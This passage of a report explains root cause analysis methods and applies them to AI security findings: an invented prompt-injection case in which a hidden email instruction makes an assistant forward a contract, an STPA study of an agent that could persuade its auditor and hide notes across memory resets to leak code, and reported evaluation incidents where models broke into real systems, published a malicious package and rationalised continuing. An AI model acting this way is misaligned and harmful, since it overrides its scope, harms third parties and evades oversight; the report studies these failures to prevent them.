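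The numbers are reliable only if the events are independent, which is doubtful here. A better disguise could raise the success rate on both routes, and hidden text could also make the outgoing message look routine, so that the user approves it. Attackers also make repeated attempts. If each email has a 7 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 52 per cent of the time, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

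Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes a more basic objection in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), which is that fault trees and other tools of their generation rest on the assumption that accidents come from components that fail. Software does not wear out, and it typically causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) makes the same point about systems that reconfigure themselves while running, where hazards can arise from components that interact normally. F1 fits this description, since the assistant can forward documents on instruction and did so. An analyst can add such an event to a fault tree, but the method gives little help in identifying it.

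### The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System

Fault trees also tend to trace causes only as far as the equipment. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US naval aviation, extends the analysis to the organisation. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) lists it among four systems methods that safety researchers have used widely since the turn of the century. HFACS is based on James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which an accident occurs when holes in successive defences happen to line up.

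Investigators establish the facts, then assign each contributing factor to a category on one of four levels, starting with the act closest to the accident and working upwards. They can then count how often each category occurs across many accidents.

| Level | Typical entries in aviation | Possible entry for F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | A pilot's error, or a deliberate breach of a rule | The assistant calls the email tool on a stranger's instruction |
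| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, poor communication, bad weather | Outside text and the user's request arrive in one block |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor planning, a known problem left alone | An administrator lets the assistant write to any address |
| Organisational influences | Budgets, staffing, company culture | Nobody has time or money for a security review before launch |

The upper two levels of HFACS are the useful ones for an AI assessment, because testers can use them as a reminder to talk to the administrator and the budget holder. The lowest level is hard to apply to AI. It separates errors from violations, which requires knowing what the actor meant to do, and outsiders could not establish that for Copilot after EchoLeak. The categories for preconditions describe people in cockpits, so they cover fatigue but not training data or scaffolds. HFACS also only sorts factors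 that investigators have already found, so it will not reveal a factor that nobody looked for.

### STAMP, and CAST in a plane crash

*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* presents Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as a way to get past assigning blame. STAMP treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process, receives feedback, and relies on a "process model", its picture of the process's current state. Losses occur when the controls fail to keep the system within its safety constraints. This can happen even when every part works as designed, because a controller's process model is out of date or feedback never arrives.

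In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while operators were warming it up after maintenance. The protective devices did what their designers intended, as Leveson points out, so a search for a broken part would have found very little. One device closed to keep liquid out of the flare that burns off waste gas, but this also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose. Everyone involved believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid they were heating. Tests had once proved this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them.

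CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the procedure for investigating accidents with this model. Red Hat's *Better outage retrospectives* adapts it to software outages and divides the work into five steps: gather the basic information, model the control structure, analyse how each component contributed to the loss, identify flaws in the structure as a whole, and create an improvement programme.

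*Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, uses the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 as an example. The plane took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed because the runway was too short. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors expert, carried out the analysis.

He began with the losses (death, injury and the destruction of an aircraft) and the hazard, the system state that can lead to them. Here the hazard was an aircraft operating on the wrong runway. Negating the hazard gives the constraint that the controls should have enforced, that aircraft must not operate on the wrong runway.

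An investigator builds the control structure outwards from the physical event, adding a component only when the ones already in the diagram leave something unexplained. The aircraft had no failures, so Nelson added the crew that controlled it. To explain the crew's actions, he added the airline, the air traffic controller, the airport authority, the company that drew the charts and several federal offices.

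For each component, Nelson then recorded its safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the mistaken beliefs behind them and the context. The crew taxied to runway 26 instead of runway 22 and did not check the compass heading against the runway. They also chatted for 40 seconds when the rules allowed only talk about the flight. A conventional report could have ended with these errors, but Nelson also recorded the conditions the crew faced. Construction had changed the taxi route, and their airport chart did not show the change. It was dark, the crew were short of sleep, and the two runways looked very similar from where they stopped. They had already noticed faulty lighting, so they assumed the missing runway lights were part of the same problem. The context for their conversation included Comair's bankruptcy and its demands for large wage concessions from its pilots.

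The flaw in the structure appears only when the components are examined together, because each organisation had a reason to think that another would tell the pilots about the construction. A local notice described it, and the airport authority trusted the notice system to inform crews. Comair received the notice by fax but left it out of the flight papers, trusting that the airport's recorded broadcast would include it. The air traffic controller did not put all the local notices on the broadcast. The controller was also covering tower and radar alone, because the guidance that called for two people was only verbal and the local facility took it as a preference.

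### CAST applied to the obeyed email

The same steps work for F1. The loss is the unauthorised disclosure of company documents, and the hazard is an assistant that sends data to a recipient the user did not choose. The assistant is in the middle of the control structure. The user gives it tasks, the administrator sets its permissions, the security team filters what reaches it, and a product manager decides which safeguards it ships with. The assistant and the reasons in this table are invented, but in a real case the reasons would come from interviews and logs.

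| Controller | Action | Why it seemed reasonable | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Asked for a summary of the inbox | A summary reads mail and does not send any | No notice that a message had gone out |
| Assistant | Sent the contract | The instruction stood in the same block as the user's request | No marker of who had written which line |
| Administrator | Allowed mail to any address | Staff write to new customers every day | No list of the addresses the assistant used |
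| Security team | Relied on the mail filter | The filter had worked well against phishing aimed at people | No reports of hidden text that got through |
| Product manager | Released without an approval step | Trial users had complained about constant prompts | No test results on hostile email |

As at Lexington, the controllers relied on one another. The product manager assumed that the filter would stop malicious mail, the security team assumed that the product could read any mail safely, and the administrator assumed both. Nobody received information about what the assistant had sent, so none of them would have noticed when it forwarded the first contract.

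The recommendations go to named controllers. The developers should prevent outside text from triggering actions, the administrator should receive a regular list of new recipients, and the company should make one person responsible for prompt injection and require a review whenever the assistant gains a tool. A fault tree would not have produced the two recommendations to the company. They might also prevent failures in the other patterns, since a review of new tools could have caught the excessive credentials in F9.

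CAST takes far more work than five whys. It requires access to people at every level, which an outside tester with two weeks and a test account does not have. It also produces a long list of contributing factors without ranking them, so the company still has to decide what to repair first. The analyst chooses where the diagram ends, and one who ends it at the company will not ask why the model's developer sold a model that has trouble distinguishing instructions from data.

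The assistant's row is the weakest in the table. Investigators can ask an administrator what she believed and check her answer against her emails, but a language model's written reasoning is at best a partial substitute for that evidence.

### STPA and a frontier AI safety case

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same kind of diagram before anything has gone wrong. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous if the controller does not take it, takes it when it should not, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. The analyst then works out how each dangerous case could come about.

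*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Korbak and colleagues had sketched this safety case for an AI company whose agent runs research experiments on confidential code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so it checks the agent's work with monitoring models, automated code review and a human auditor. Mylius looked for ways the code could still leak and worked through four in detail.

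- The developers notice an attempt to steal code but delay the shutdown, because the research is urgent and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- The scaffold orders a reset of the agent's memory, a bug leaves part of it intact, and nothing checks that the reset worked.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that a malicious piece of work is harmless, and no second person reviews the decision.
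- The agent hides notes to itself in small, permitted changes to files, and so carries information across the resets.

Only the second involves a malfunction. In the others, the software does what its designers specified, and the causes lie in authority, persuasion and an assumption about how the agent would use its files. Testing the agent alone would probably not reveal the first.

The exercise supports only a modest claim, that STPA can bring organisational and human causes into an AI safety case that had not spelled them out. Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be exhaustive, the system was hypothetical, and nobody analysed the same case by another method for comparison. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic approaches might find the same factors. On the effort required, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found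 defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though that estimate was made with hindsight. A company that has done an STPA can reuse the diagram and the list of unsafe actions in a later CAST investigation.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin doser and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the steps were still usable but needed adapting to opaque models, autonomy and complex outputs. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote AI-specific prompts for analysts, but only for simple systems with a single controller. They left for later work any systems that have several agents, modify their own training or have no single controller.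 An investigator would therefore have to extend the method before using it on a breakout that involved many agents.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recommend STAMP for AI but doubt that it will transfer unchanged. Their first reason is that engineers specify ordinary software as a procedure, whereas a model learns its behaviour from examples. In F1, therefore, no document states when the assistant should call the email tool, so an investigator has no rule to compare its action with.

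STAMP requires a list of losses, and another doubt is that listing social and ethical harms this way may leave out much of what matters to the people affected. The doubt most relevant to assessors is that every diagram leaves something out. Kroll and colleagues warn that a more detailed diagram makes people more likely to assume that a system is safe because it passed the analysis. They also report an older dispute over whether added controls make a complex system safer or merely more complex. Following Leveson, they answer that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and check it against that model, and that redesigning the system so that the hazard cannot arise is better still.

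### Causes across many events

All of these methods start from one event, and most organisations don't have the resources to analyse every event fully. Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs had this problem with common events such as falls and medication errors, most of which did little harm individually. They introduced aggregate root cause analysis, which Neily and colleagues described in 2003. Staff log a few standard facts about each event. At set intervals, originally every quarter, a team reviews all the events of one type together, draws a single diagram of how they usually unfold, identifies recurring causes, and chooses actions with a measure of success for each. The hospitals still analyse serious events individually.

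Analyzing incidents together helps partly for statistical reasons. One fall on the way to the toilet at night could be due to almost anything, but thirty suggest a problem with lighting or staffing. Some detail is lost, because the log contains only what its designers thought to ask. Mills and colleagues (2005) reviewed the hospitals' aggregate analyses of falls and found that the hospitals had fully carried out about three in five of the planned actions. In the remaining cases, even a sound analysis had only a partial effect or none.

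Google's engineers write a review, or "postmortem", after each significant outage, using a standard template with separate fields for the trigger and the root cause. *The Site Reliability Workbook* (Beyer and colleagues, 2018) tallies the triggers from a sample of thousands of these reviews, written between 2010 and 2017.

| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| New version of a program | 37% |
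| Configuration change | 31% |
| Change in users' behaviour | 9% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change by a service provider | 5% |
| Decline in performance | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

The root causes identified were software (41.35 per cent), failures in the development process (20.23 per cent), complex system behaviour (16.90 per cent), deployment planning (6.74 per cent) and network failure (2.75 per cent), with the rest in smaller categories.

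The triggers are more useful than the root causes. Google's own changes set off 68 per cent of the outages, which is a good argument for releasing changes gradually and being able to reverse them quickly, whatever the underlying fault. "Software", the root cause recorded for 41 per cent, is too broad a category to explain much. The figures cover only outages serious enough for a review, and they depend on how each reviewer filled in the form. An AI developer could keep the same tally and might learn, for instance, that most new findings follow a change of model or system prompt. It would need narrower categories of cause than "the model", which is as broad as "software".

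Counting causes within one organisation still misses those that are rare in each organisation but common overall. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) relays international regulators' call for companies to share what they learn and analyse it by theme across the industry.

### Objections to the single root cause

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, rejected the idea of a root cause in his paper *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). Hospitals, airlines and power stations have many defences, so a single fault rarely causes a disaster. Several small faults have to combine, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. He argued that calling one of them the root reflects a social need to blame something local, rather than a technical understanding of failure. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare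 call the temptation to name a single cause "root cause seduction" and compare the result to whack-a-mole, because the organisation keeps fixing symptoms and having the same accident.

Cook's objection holds for explaining a failure. F1 needed the email, the merged text, the open permissions and the missing approval, so it makes no sense to ask which of them *really* caused the leak. But the distinction between factors matters for prevention, because those that were equally necessary for one failure can differ greatly in how many others they make possible. A finding can therefore have more than one root cause, and an analyst who names one need not claim that it is the only one. Cook also observed that the mixture of hidden faults in a complex system keeps changing, so a new cause may take the place of one that is removed.

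*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally et al., 2017) criticizes how hospitals investigate incidents. It lists eight problems, beginning with the unhealthy quest for "the" root cause. The others include investigations that vary in quality and internal politics that can distort their conclusions. The resulting risk controls are often badly designed, and the staff who reported an incident may never hear what came of it. Each hospital investigates its own incidents in isolation, and when many people contributed to a harm, it becomes unclear who should act. None of these problems is an argument against tracing causes, and most apply equally to an AI company that investigates its own product under time pressure as a release date approaches.

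Knowing the outcome distorts any such account. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care described in real cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. An investigator who opens the transcript of F1 with the malicious line already highlighted is in the same position as those anaesthetists. The administrator who allowed mail to any address saw only a routine request. Saying what someone should have done does not explain why they did something else. MIT OpenCourseWare advises investigators to assume that people acted reasonably given what they knew, and to find out why the action made sense to them.

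Blame also discourages reporting, because people who expect punishment stop coming forward. It tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the failure. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian. *Why do work systems fail* notes that the car's sensors had identified the pedestrian but that safety systems had been disabled. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who is held responsible for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. An employee who must approve every email the assistant drafts could easily become one.

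Google's reviews are "blameless" for this reason. Their writers assume everyone meant well, describe what people did and knew at the time, and look for changes to the system. AI security reviews need to treat the model the same way. "The model was tricked" may be true, but it names the nearest actor and ends the inquiry too early, as "pilot error" used to in aviation. A blameless review can also leave nobody responsible for the repair, which is why CAST addresses its recommendations to particular controllers. Openness also has limited value if those in charge ignore what they hear. Kroll and colleagues recall that engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch.

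### Whether the analyses prevent recurrence

The best evidence comes from healthcare, and most of it is discouraging. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses from eight years at one American academic medical institution. Several types of event kept recurring even though the institution had analysed them repeatedly. Training was the most common type of solution, making up 20 per cent of the 731 proposed, and reinforcement of existing policy made up another 15 per cent. Both rely on people being more careful rather than on changes to the system they work in.

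A systematic review by Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020) covered 21 studies and found only two that established an improvement in patient safety. The reviewers concluded that root cause analysis is useful for identifying causes but not for putting effective preventive measures in place. This is partly because improvement is hard to demonstrate. Serious events are rare in any one hospital, so a real improvement can take years to show, and few hospitals have a comparison group. Still, after two decades of routine use, it is now up to those who recommend the method to show that it works.

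One encouraging case also comes from the veterans' hospitals. Staff there studied root cause analyses of suicides and suicide attempts on psychiatric wards and found that patients often used fittings such as doors and wardrobes to hang themselves. The hospitals drew up a checklist of such hazards and removed them ward by ward. Watts and colleagues (2012) reported that the suicide rate fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 ward admissions. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other explanations, and the number of deaths was small. But unlike in the failures, the analysts pooled many events and the repair changed the building instead of reminding the staff, and both differences probably matter.

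The evidence for methods based on STAMP concerns hazards found, not accidents prevented. Leveson describes a comparison at a fertiliser plant between STPA and HAZOP, an older technique in which a team searches for deviations from normal operation. Both teams were experienced, and neither knew that the plant had later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a requirement for cutting off a gas supply that had contributed to the fire. The researchers found both methods useful but judged that the HAZOP results did not adequately cover some kinds of cause. The comparison covered only one plant, with one team for each method, and Leveson created STPA, the method that performed better.

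AI assessors can measure recurrence much more directly than a hospital can. To test a fix, the testers who found F1 can send the same email, and new versions of it, as often as they like, whereas a hospital can't repeatedly stage a patient's fall to see whether a new handrail works.

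## Testing whether a suspected cause is the real one

Testers can check a suspected cause by running the system as it was, running it again with only that cause changed, and comparing how often the harm occurs. In September 2026 Anthropic published a long series of such experiments on its own models, which had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The results contradicted part of what the company had said in July.

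### Measuring the effect of one factor

The causal test is a subtraction:

effect = rate of harm in unchanged replays − rate of harm in replays with one factor removed or altered

In F1, the assistant forwarded the contract in 14 of 20 runs. The main suspected cause is the scaffold, which puts outside text in the same block as the user's request. Suppose the testers mark the email as outside text, change nothing else, and the assistant then forwards the contract in 8 of 20 runs. The forwarding rate falls from 70 to 40 per cent, a drop of 30 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.40 × 0.60/20) = 0.15, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 59 points. The marking might therefore have almost no effect, or it might prevent most of the forwarding. If the rates stayed the same over 100 runs on each side, the interval would narrow to between 17 and 43 points.

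Testing a rare failure takes far more runs. If F2 succeeds one time in ten and a change halves that rate, testers need roughly 430 runs with the change and 430 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They could write a more effective invitation first and experiment on that, but that invitation might work for a different reason.

The unchanged replays are essential because the original run is a poor baseline. Investigators chose that run because it ended in harm, and harm may be rare when the same run is replayed unchanged.

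Removing the email tool would bring F1 to zero, and so would completely separating outside text from the user's request. Each change has an effect of 70 points because the leak needed both conditions, so the effects do not add up to 100 per cent. The test identifies contributing factors, but analysts still have to work out which of them makes the most other failures possible.

A test that shows no effect can also mislead. If an attacker hides the same instruction in an email and in its attachment, deleting only one changes nothing, because the other can still cause the leak. Or the change may have been too weak. Before ruling out a suspected cause, testers should try a stronger version of the change and remove likely substitutes at the same time.

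### Replay, removal and resampling

In a full replay, testers start again from the beginning with the same inputs, versions and settings. Everything the model does can vary, so this gives the best estimate of how often the failure occurs. Repeated replays are slow when a single run takes a day, and sometimes a replay is not allowed, such as when it would mean attacking a third party's server again.

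Removal, which machine-learning researchers call ablation, means taking out one component, such as a tool, a memory or a line of the system prompt, and running the task again. It is suited to suspected causes in the scaffold or the permissions. But removing an assistant's email tool would not show why it obeyed the email, because without the tool it cannot forward anything.

In resampling, testers give the model a recorded transcript up to a chosen point, often with an edit, and the model continues from there. They can collect hundreds of versions of one decision without repeating the hours before it, and they can change a single line. However, everything before the chosen point stays fixed, so if the transcript already contains harmful steps, the model may continue them because they are there.

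### Four incidents behind one open connection

Anthropic examined four incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", on a machine belonging to a fictional company. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a mistake in the environment had left a connection open. The same outside partner had built the environment in all four cases. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

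| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials to enter a security vendor's database | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
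| An internal research model (one run) | Lost its target to an automatic shutdown, looked for it elsewhere and broke into an unrelated system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, and entered a third party's system | The model used up its token budget, the amount of text it may process |

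The company found the first three in July by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, among transcripts that the scan had missed, and has not yet studied it in the same depth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

### What stopped Mythos 5 and what did not

In a run of 1,881 actions, Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30, settled on publishing the package by action 69 and published it around action 1,400. Its written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation, so the obvious suspected cause was a false belief. If that was the cause, correcting the belief should have stopped the attack.

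Anthropic first checked whether the model could have told from the tool outputs that the systems were real. Researchers showed each output from the run, on its own, to separate instances of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and took no position on the remaining 27 per cent. Part of this gap must come from asking the question directly, since the separate instances had no other task. That explains the outputs on which the model took no position better than those it described as simulated.

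The researchers then edited the transcript shortly before the model committed itself to harmful steps.

| Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, added at action 67 | The model wrote that the target might be real in 88 per cent of resamples, up from about 11. It acted outside its test environment in about 45 per cent, the same as before |
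| One line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | The model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22 per cent of resamples it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| A reminder of the task's scope as the last message | The model stopped at once in 90 per cent |
| The same reminder one, two or three turns earlier | The model stopped in 55, 45 and 40 per cent |
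| No reminder | The model never stopped |

The added signs of realism changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did, so its stated belief cannot have been the whole cause. The belief did matter, because one unambiguous line saying that the server was not a replica prevented the upload. The results fit a model that goes ahead as long as some doubt remains to justify it. But the model may simply have taken the line as a hint about what the testers wanted, since servers do not normally announce that they are not replicas.

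The reminders had the same wording at every distance, so wording cannot explain the fall from 90 to 40 per cent. The model's own recent activity also seems to matter. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that it also distorted how the model read new evidence. Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to whatever they read last. Adding three turns of harmless work between the reminder and the decision would help separate the two explanations.

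The model's answers to questions changed in the same direction. The researchers interrupted the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the decision to publish, about 88 per cent of the answers said they might. By action 250 the figure was about 15 per cent, and when the package went online it was close to zero. An investigator who had questioned the model only at that point might have concluded that it had never suspected its actions could affect real systems. Late in the run, after the software had condensed the earlier transcript for the second time, the figure jumped to about 40 per cent and then settled around 30 per cent.

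A separate incident gave similar results. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer (AISI, 2026). Anthropic replayed that transcript too. A warning about harm to real people, written into the model's notes before the attack began, cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83 to 13 per cent, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the researchers inserted explicit proof that the developers were real.

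AISI ran its own experiments in simulated copies of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers. Two organisations have thus found that a model's acknowledgement of harm poorly predicts whether it will stop. The targets in AISI's copies really were simulated, which makes the model's excuse harder to dismiss, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence anyway.

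### Different causes behind the same symptom

Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company through the open connection, but the experiments point to a different cause, the model's belief that it was authorised. When asked, it said the company was real 89 per cent of the time and that it had authorisation 75 per cent of the time. Anthropic tested the two beliefs separately. In unedited resamples, the model engaged with the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old left the rate at about 67 per cent. A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to about 23 per cent, nearly all of it read-only, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

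For Opus 4.7, then, the factor that mattered was its assumption that it had permission. Ownership or authorisation came up in its reasoning in only 1.5 per cent of reruns. Yet when the researchers asked who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it had none.

The internal research model had stopped by itself, but resampling showed that this was unusual. In continuations starting from the point where it recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If the chance of stopping were 5.5 per cent in every stretch of ten actions, independent of the others, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and a model that has explained the evidence away once may keep doing so.

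Realism affected whether this model backed off. It never backed off when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it. The model always backed off when they wrote that the company was real, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14 per cent of the time. The neutral opening is the better baseline for the other two because it includes any effect of interfering with the reasoning at all.

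The researchers also added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When they resampled from the point where the model's target had disappeared, it gave up within four turns every time. When they resampled from the later point where it was weighing whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40 per cent of the time. The lack of an exit was therefore a contributing factor, and a strong one early in the run. The early Opus 4.6 is further evidence of this, since it kept trying to abort with a command that a configuration error had disabled.

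### How the experiments changed the July account

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). On this account, the models had been misinformed and arguably had good reason to take real systems for simulated ones. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still listed an operational failure but added two problems in the models. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness, which means being willing to risk harm to finish a task. In that assessment, Anthropic also concedes that it should not have relied on what Claude had written to make such strong claims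 about what Claude believed.

The operational cause still matters, because none of the four incidents would have happened with the connection closed. But the experiments undermined the idea that this was nearly the whole explanation, because the choice of model also made a large difference in the same situation. When the researchers gave nine models the Mythos 5 transcript at the point of decision, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23 per cent of the time, while most of the others declined more than half the time.

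Sealing the environment prevents every failure that depends on an accidental connection, but it would not have prevented the AISI incident, because AISI had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose.

Another part of the July account looks weaker in hindsight. Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but it warned against reading much into three cases. That warning was sound, because at 5.5 per cent the encouraging outcome looks mostly like luck.

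The evidence better supports the suggestion made in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. A reminder stopped Mythos 5, but its influence faded within three turns. A line in the opening prompt might therefore have had little influence by the time the model decided to publish the package, dozens of actions later. On the other hand, the model would have read that line before taking any harmful step, and in the AISI replays a warning worked far better before the attack than during it. A full replay with the scope stated at the start would test the suggestion more directly than either experiment.

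### The search for an origin in training

Biased reasoning may have contributed to the incidents. Anthropic looked for the origin of that bias in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, but could not identify a single root cause.

If the rewards had encouraged biased reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on. In Mythos 5, the share of training episodes flagged for mild forms of it instead fell from 3.4 per cent early on to 2.0 per cent late. The form closest to the incident, in which the model excused a reckless or dishonest act because its surroundings were simulated, appeared in about 0.025 per cent of episodes. Those cases clustered in computer tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of a flaw. The model was right that these tasks were simulated, but the company suggests that so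 much practice in simulations may make models more likely to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The flagging depends on what the model writes down, so it would miss a bias that the model acted on but never stated.

One experiment comes close to a causal test of training. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider set of "alignment environments". In one kind, the task is impossible for a legitimate reason and the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. In simulated scenarios scored from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more bias, the copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 5.2 for their common starting point. This is good evidence that such training reduces the behaviour in simulations. How the score relates to the incident is less clear, because several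 older models scored worse than Mythos 5 but did nothing as serious in the published cases.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments but released another without them, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now regards that choice as a mistake that probably contributed to the problem. But the released version also differed in being penalised during training for unnecessary clarifying questions, and a model that has learned not to ask might be less likely to check whether a target is in scope. Comparing the two versions therefore cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

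The August post proposed another cause, flawed training tasks that reward cheating. To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such tasks. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, that model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, never did. Adding a suspected cause shows that it can produce a behaviour. To show that it did so in Mythos 5, Anthropic would have to retrain Mythos 5 without the flawed tasks and find that the behaviour had gone, which is far more expensive than resampling a transcript. Anthropic describes cheating in training as only one of several possible causes.

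### How far to trust the results

Other language models did much of the measuring by reading the outputs and judging, for example, whether Mythos 5 had gone ahead. Anthropic could not check all of these judgements by hand, and is more confident in differences between conditions than in absolute rates. This caution is justified, because at action 67 Mythos 5 acted outside its environment in about 45 per cent of resamples in one experiment and proceeded in about 77 per cent in another. The two experiments used different measures and followed the model for different numbers of turns. Comparisons between conditions are still fair if the grader is equally strict in both, but not if the inserted text itself affects its judgements.

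In the longer replays, a Claude model invented the responses of the outside systems. No resampled run started from the beginning, so some of the harmful actions may have followed from harmful steps already in the transcript. This is a particular concern for a result called momentum.

The models' reports about themselves depended on how the researchers asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 per cent when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time. Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave weak signs that it was less certain than its writing suggested, but the company calls those results inconclusive.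 The company still says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd because too much trust in written reasoning produced the July account.

Outsiders can check only part of this. US Congress member Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had withheld its logs and the results of its follow-up experiments. A week later, Anthropic published those results and the Mythos 5 transcript. Readers can now compare the transcript with Anthropic's description, but they cannot repeat the resampling without access to the model, which Anthropic restricts.

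METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is in a better position because, under an agreement for an initial eight weeks, it can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covers the company's use of AI to speed up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation of the incidents, whose findings were apparently still to come.

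### Software that looks for the responsible step

Resampling requires choosing where to start, and in a transcript of 1,881 actions, choosing takes a lot of reading. Researchers have tried to automate this step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to name the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

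Those scores come from models that are now well out of date, so they are a starting point but don't show how current models perform. The definition remains more useful because it describes a causal test, which is to correct the step and run the system again to see whether it succeeds. But human experts created the answer key by reading the logs, and a program scores well by agreeing with them, so nobody has to run that test.

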